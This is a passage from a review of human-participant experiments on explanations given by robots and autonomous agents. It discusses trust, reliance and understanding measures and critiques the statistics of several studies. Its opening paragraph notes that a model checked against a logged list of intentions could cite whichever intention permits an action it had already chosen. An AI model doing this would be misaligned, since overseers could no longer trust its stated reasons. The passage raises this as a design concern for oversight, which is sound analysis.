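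Designers could avoid part of the problem by storing the intentions outside the model. A separate program could keep the list of current intentions, require the model to name one with each command, and carry out the command only if it belongs to that intention. The log would then record which intention permitted each action, but not why the model named that intention, since the model could pick whichever one allowed the action it was going to take anyway.

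## Tests with human participants

An operator can get a faithful explanation of why the robot removed drive 2 and still misunderstand it or trust the robot more than they should. Only experiments with people can show how often this happens. Researchers have run several, but the results are hard to combine because the experiments measured different things.

### Six measures

| Measure | What participants do | What it can miss |
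|---|---|---|
| Preference | Choose between explanations or rank them | People may prefer an explanation that helps them less |
| Satisfaction | Rate an explanation, for example for clarity or usefulness | A false explanation can be clear |
| Felt understanding | Rate how well they understand the system | They may be mistaken |
| Prediction | Say what the system is trying to do or will do next | They may predict well without knowing the system's reasons |
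| Trust | Respond to statements such as "I trust the autonomous system" | The system may not deserve it |
| Correct reliance | Make a decision, see the system's advice, and decide again | The results may not carry over to more serious decisions |

Preference, satisfaction, felt understanding and trust are easy to measure because they only require a questionnaire, but measuring prediction and correct reliance requires a task with right and wrong answers.

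For correct reliance, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of intrusion alerts for drones, uses two scores. They apply to cases in which the person and the system disagree at first:

Relative positive AI reliance = wrong first judgements that the person corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgements followed by right advice

Relative positive self-reliance = right first judgements that the person kept despite wrong advice / all right first judgements followed by wrong advice

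Suppose an operator at the dock decides which drives are faulty, then sees the robot's opinion and its reasons. In ten cases she is wrong and the robot is right, and she changes her mind in nine, so she scores 0.9 for accepting correct advice. In ten other cases she is right and the robot is wrong, but she changes her mind in seven, so she scores only 0.3 for keeping her own correct judgement. The explanations might still do very well on a trust questionnaire. Causal chains carry this risk because a chain is just as coherent when the robot has misread the light.

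### Contrastive, full and no explanations

Winikoff tested explanations from goal-plan trees on adults he recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They read about three situations with a robot making pancakes and three with a drone helping with search and rescue. He randomly assigned participants to get a full explanation of each action, a contrastive explanation, or no explanation. A contrastive explanation keeps only the reasons for choosing the action over an alternative. At the end, all participants saw the full and contrastive explanations together and said which they preferred.

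Winikoff received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who had failed at least one attention check and another 27 whose answers to a single question about trust didn't match their answers to a longer set, leaving 104. He doesn't give the group sizes, but the averages he reports are consistent with 34 people receiving contrastive explanations and 35 receiving full ones, which would leave 35 who received none.

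| What the robot or drone did | Explanation people preferred | Significant differences in confidence that it acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none |
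| Flew towards a charging station | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Gave supplies to a first responder | No significant preference | None |
| Flew towards the depot to get supplies | No significant preference | None |

The preferences for contrastive explanations are easy to understand. The full explanation for going to the cupboard gave five reasons, including that the robot hadn't collected the ingredients and that it hadn't collected everything it needed. The contrastive explanation gave only one, that all the ingredients were at home. For the spatula and the charging station, the contrastive explanations probably answered a question participants weren't asking.

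Among participants who saw only one kind of explanation, ratings of quality and level of detail didn't differ significantly between the kinds. Contrastive explanations made participants feel they understood better in only one situation, mixing by hand.

Participants trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, the medians were 3.5 and 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). But when Winikoff compares these groups with the one that got no explanation, he gives the full-explanation medians as 3.17 for the robot and 3.0 for the drone, so he seems to have swapped them in one of the two places. The difference in medians is therefore either half a point for both systems, or about a third of a point for the robot and two thirds for the drone.

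With no explanation, median trust was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. Trust was slightly higher with contrastive explanations and slightly lower with full ones, but neither difference was significant. Winikoff nevertheless writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with giving none. His tests instead showed lower confidence that the system had acted correctly, and only in two of the six situations.

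These were also the two situations in which people preferred the full explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations lower confidence. Participants without an explanation may also have assumed there was a good reason for the action and given it little thought. In the drone's case, the full explanation mentioned its goal of supporting search and rescue, which may have reminded people that it was flying away from someone it had agreed to guide.

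The more tests a researcher runs, the more likely it is that one of them is significant by chance. Winikoff mentions a correction for this, the Holm method, only for the comparisons that include the group without explanations. There it presumably covers the three pairs of groups within each test, but not the fact that he repeated the test for six situations. If we apply the Holm method across the situations, or across the two systems in the case of trust, the results change as follows:

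- All four significant preferences remain significant.
- Both differences in trust between contrastive and full explanations remain significant.
- Contrastive explanations still increase confidence over full ones for the cupboard, but not for the mixing.
- The difference in felt understanding is no longer significant.
- The lower confidence with full explanations than with none narrowly misses significance in both situations.

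The surprising finding that an explanation can be worse than nothing is therefore one of the weaker results.

The wording of the explanations may have affected the drone's trust scores too. In the last two situations, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but in the printed full explanations its task was to guide the first responder. The contrastive explanations don't include this mistake. Participants rated their trust in the drone right after these situations, so the lower trust in the full group may partly be a sensible reaction to the mistake.

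Both systems behaved sensibly in every situation, so Winikoff could treat higher trust as a better result. The experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would also increase trust in a robot that was making a mistake.

### Goals or beliefs

Winikoff notes that the results of earlier evaluations of BDI agents also varied between scenarios. He took the pancake robot from one of these evaluations, *Do You Get It?* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010). Another, *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, 2010), is about virtual agents in training exercises, where trainees learn more if they understand the agents' behaviour.

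In 2017, Kaptein and colleagues compared explanations by goals with explanations by beliefs, using 19 children and 19 adults who watched a small humanoid robot perform actions related to managing diabetes. The adults tended to prefer explanations by goals more than the children did. Whether it is better to mention the goal or the belief therefore depends on the action and on who is asking.

### Working out what a robot is doing

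In the previous experiments, participants knew what the robot was trying to do. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, studied which steps a robot should mention first when someone who doesn't know what it is doing meets it in a warehouse corridor and asks for its plan.

Their program keeps a model of the plans that the listener thinks the robot might have. It then looks for the set of actions *o* with the highest value of

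log P(o | robot's plan) − log E[P(o | π)]

Here P(o | π) is the probability that a robot with plan π would mention those actions, and E is the average over the plans π that the listener considers possible. If the listener thinks there are four possible plans, she learns nothing from hearing an action that is in all of them, but she can identify the robot's plan from an action that is only in that plan. An action that isn't in the robot's plan gets a value of minus infinity, so the program never chooses a false statement.

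Ten people each worked through 12 scenarios on a screen. In every scenario, the robot had to pick up two objects and leave through one of three doors. The program revealed the robot's plan one step at a time, in plan order, in reverse order, or with the most informative steps first. After each step, participants chose among three possible goals or said that they didn't know. In plan order, one explanation starts with the robot going to the central corridor, reaching the warehouse doors and entering the blue warehouse. In the informative order, it starts with the red circle and the blue cube the robot will pick up, followed by the door it will use.

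With the informative order, 85% of guesses were right after participants had seen 20% of the plan, or about two steps. Participants needed to see about half the plan in reverse order, or almost all of it in plan order, to reach the same accuracy. On average, participants found the right goal at a significantly earlier step with the informative order than with plan order (p = 0.0014) or reverse order (p = 0.04).

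Ten people is a small sample. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because "I will grab a red circle" already states part of the robot's goal, which was to collect two particular objects and leave through a particular door. The experiment mostly shows that people quickly learn a robot's goal after the robot tells them what it is.

That is still useful advice for designers, because programs usually describe a plan's steps in order. It also qualifies Katz's view that the goal is a poor answer to "why?", because someone who meets the robot in a corridor doesn't know the goal and may need to hear it first.

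Madumal and colleagues tested their causal models of StarCraft II by having 120 participants watch an agent play, read explanations of its actions, and then predict what it would do. Participants given causal explanations predicted its actions better than those in the comparison groups. In a follow-up with 90 participants, explanations with opportunity chains also did better than two alternatives.

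Better prediction is stronger evidence than a high rating, but it doesn't show that the explanations were faithful, because the causal models describe the game and not the agent. Someone who has learned that barracks produce marines and that marines help win the game can predict a competent player quite well without knowing how it chooses. A better test would include an agent with a bad habit, such as building depots it doesn't need. If the explanations only taught people about the game, participants would expect the agent to stop building them.

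### Preferences for causal explanations

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2023) asked whether people prefer explanations from a formal causal analysis to ones from rules of thumb. They showed 189 people aged 18 to 65 simulated driving scenes. After each action by the car, participants ranked seven explanations, all in the form "The car did this because ...". Four came from the causal analysis and cited facts about the current state, rewards, the likely results of actions, or future states. The other three came from older methods and cited only the first three kinds of information.

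In each of these three categories, people preferred the causal version. But the complete ranking is more interesting:

1. Causal explanations by facts about the state, tied with causal explanations by future states
2. The older method's explanations by facts about the state
3. Causal explanations by rewards, tied with causal explanations by the likely results of actions
4. The older method's explanations by rewards
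5. The older method's explanations by the likely results of actions

Participants preferred explanations from a rule of thumb that cited the current situation to explanations from a formal analysis that cited rewards. The content of an explanation therefore mattered as well as the method that produced it. Nashed and colleagues corrected for all 21 comparisons between pairs of methods, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance. But it shows only which explanations participants preferred, not whether they understood the car.

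Gyevnar and colleagues compared explanations from CEMA, their program for self-driving cars, with ones written by people. They asked 54 people in the United States to watch animated driving scenes and explain the car's behaviour in their own words. For each scene, they combined the 25 best human explanations with five from CEMA. Another 200 people each rated ten randomly chosen explanations from this set.

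CEMA's explanations scored 3.31 out of 5 on average, and the human explanations scored 0.16 less. Half of the participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold type. Among the other half, the human explanations scored 0.22 less than CEMA's, a significant difference. The overall difference is harder to interpret because the paper gives a p-value of 0.21, but the printed standard error of 0.08 implies one of about 0.05.

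This is a good result for a program, but matching the human explanations is easier than it sounds, because the people who wrote them were spectators guessing why a car had changed lanes. An explanation can be as good as theirs without giving the car's actual reason.

Gyevnar and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire, which half of the participants answered before rating the explanations and the other half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, compared with an average of 1.53. This effect is small and may have little to do with CEMA, because only five of the 30 explanations for each scene were CEMA's. Someone who read ten explanations would have seen fewer than two of CEMA's on average.

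Gyevnar and colleagues report that trust increased with people's ratings of CEMA's explanations, but not significantly with their ratings of human ones. The estimates are 0.35 and 0.12, each with a standard error of 0.15, so they aren't clearly different. People who like self-driving cars may also give higher ratings to both the cars and the explanations. Several participants said they wanted the car to drive more cautiously, which an explanation can't change.

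People's own explanations can also show what a program should include in its explanations. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked 20 people on Prolific why one plan was worse than another, or why a small change had made a problem impossible to solve. Each participant answered two questions about each of four problems.

In one problem, a driver has to deliver meat to a butcher. Unrefrigerated meat spoils after 21 minutes. The drive takes 20 minutes over a bridge, but large trucks are too heavy for the bridge and have to take a 25-minute route. One question was why the problem has no solution with a large, unrefrigerated truck. A natural answer is the weight limit, because without it the large truck could make the delivery the same way as a small one.

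Krarup and colleagues found that participants explained the differences by pointing to a detail of the problem whose removal would reduce or eliminate them. A chain from "meat delivered" to "load the small truck" could easily leave out the weight limit, because the limit never affects the small truck. The finding is further evidence that people want to know what ruled out the alternatives as well as what the chosen action was for.

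### Effects on decisions

Several studies have looked at what people do with an explanation. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) had participants judge plans, including some written by a language model. They judged more plans correctly when the model also explained them (p = 0.020). The reported statistics are not quite consistent, because Z = −4.59 would normally mean a much smaller p-value, but both values indicate an improvement. The participants' actual accuracy improved, not just their own opinion of it.

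The study also tested a planner that could revise its plans. This didn't improve people's judgements as expected, possibly because they relied too much on the planner to correct its own mistakes and so checked the revised plan less carefully. The same could happen with a robot that explains how it has adapted to a failure, since the explanation shows that the robot detected one problem but not whether it missed others.

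In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants who received explanations of a learning agent reported more trust (p = 0.034) and much less mental effort (p < 0.001) than those who did not. Both groups took about the same time in all four kinds of scenario. Lower mental effort would help a busy operator, but the study measured it only by self-report.

Winikoff describes two other results. Omeiza and colleagues found that contrastive explanations of a self-driving car didn't help people understand it significantly better than ordinary answers to "why?" did, but they made people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. An operator investigating an accident might care more about accountability than about understanding the car in general. In a 2019 study of a health app for children with diabetes, Kaptein and colleagues found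 that participants were less likely to follow the app's recommendations when it explained them. The researchers suggested that the explanations may have told participants things they already knew.

The reliance scores treat right and wrong advice separately because following advice less often is harmful when the advice is good but helpful when it is bad, and counting only how often people comply doesn't distinguish the two cases. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes, citing work by Yuan and colleagues, that a robot's explanations may improve neither understanding nor decisions. It also cites a study by Kerzel and colleagues in which offering several levels of explanation improved comprehension.

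### Who took part

| Study | Participants | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Winikoff | 104 | Adults on Prolific, 72 of them under 35 |
| Persiani and Hellström | 10 | Not described |
| Nashed and colleagues | 189 | Adults aged 18 to 65 |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | 54 writers and 200 raters | English speakers in the United States, on Prolific |
| Krarup and colleagues (2026) | 20 | English speakers on Prolific, in various occupations |

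Most of these participants read about a system or watched it on a screen. They weren't responsible for it, had no other work to do at the same time, and lost nothing if they misunderstood it. An operator knows more about the system and has less time to read, so she could prefer quite different explanations.

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested explanations on 21 people, including operators and engineers, who all worked on software for underwater vehicles. These vehicles often have poor contact with the surface, so an operator may see one spiral upwards without knowing why. The explanations come from a program that answers the operator's questions in a chat window next to a map of the mission.

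The program reconstructs the reasons for the vehicles' behaviour instead of recording them. An expert watched videos of missions and explained the vehicles' behaviour aloud, and the researchers turned the expert's reasoning into a decision tree. When an operator asks a question, the program checks the tree against the available data and gives the possible reasons, each with high, medium or low confidence.

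Chiyah Garcia and colleagues compared three styles of explanation, with seven people for each. Participants watched three videos of an operator asking questions. A brief reason for the spiral might be that the vehicle was getting its position by GPS. The detailed version added that it was doing this at the start of a survey to improve data quality. The table gives average ratings out of 7, except for trust, which is a percentage.

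| Style | Trust | Satisfaction | Understanding of how the vehicles work | Understanding of what they were doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | 76.7% | 5.56 | 5.05 | 5.57 |
| One detailed reason | 68.4% | 5.51 | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| Several brief reasons | 72.0% | 6.06 | 5.57 | 6.14 |

The only significant differences were in the understanding scores, which were highest for explanations that gave several brief reasons. These scores are all participants' opinions of whether the explanations helped them, and the experiment did not test whether participants could predict what the vehicle would do.

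The significance test for overall understanding also makes the differences between the groups look more certain than they are, because it must have counted several ratings from each participant as if they came from different people. With one score per participant, the test statistic could have reached its printed value of 17.8 only if the scores of the three groups hardly overlapped, but they overlap a lot.

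In the GPS example, the brief style left out the purpose of the action. People who worked with these vehicles presumably knew why one would need its position before a survey, so they learned nothing new from the extra link in the chain. Complete and detailed explanations had worked best in the study of song recommendations by Kulesza and colleagues, where users needed no special knowledge. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that their own participants' expertise explains the difference.

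The experiment also shows a danger of giving only one reason. In one video, the most likely explanation changed as more data arrived. Participants who had seen a list of possible reasons could expect this, but to those shown only one, the program seemed inconsistent. This may be why that group had the lowest trust, although the difference wasn't significant. A planner's record avoids this problem.

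Even these participants were watching somebody else operate the vehicles. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues tried their explanation program during a real mission with two unmanned boats on the Charles River in Boston. The program imitates the boats' decision rules with a decision tree and identified their behaviour correctly in 99% of cases. But the researchers evaluated the explanations only informally and left a formal test with people for later.

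Katz also left user tests for later, and none of the experiments described here used causal plan graphs. A useful test would put technicians in charge of the dock and have the robot misread some of the lights. Some technicians would see the shortest causal chain for each action, some only the goal, and some no explanation. The researchers could then compare how often each group stopped the robot from removing a healthy drive and how often each group interrupted it unnecessarily.
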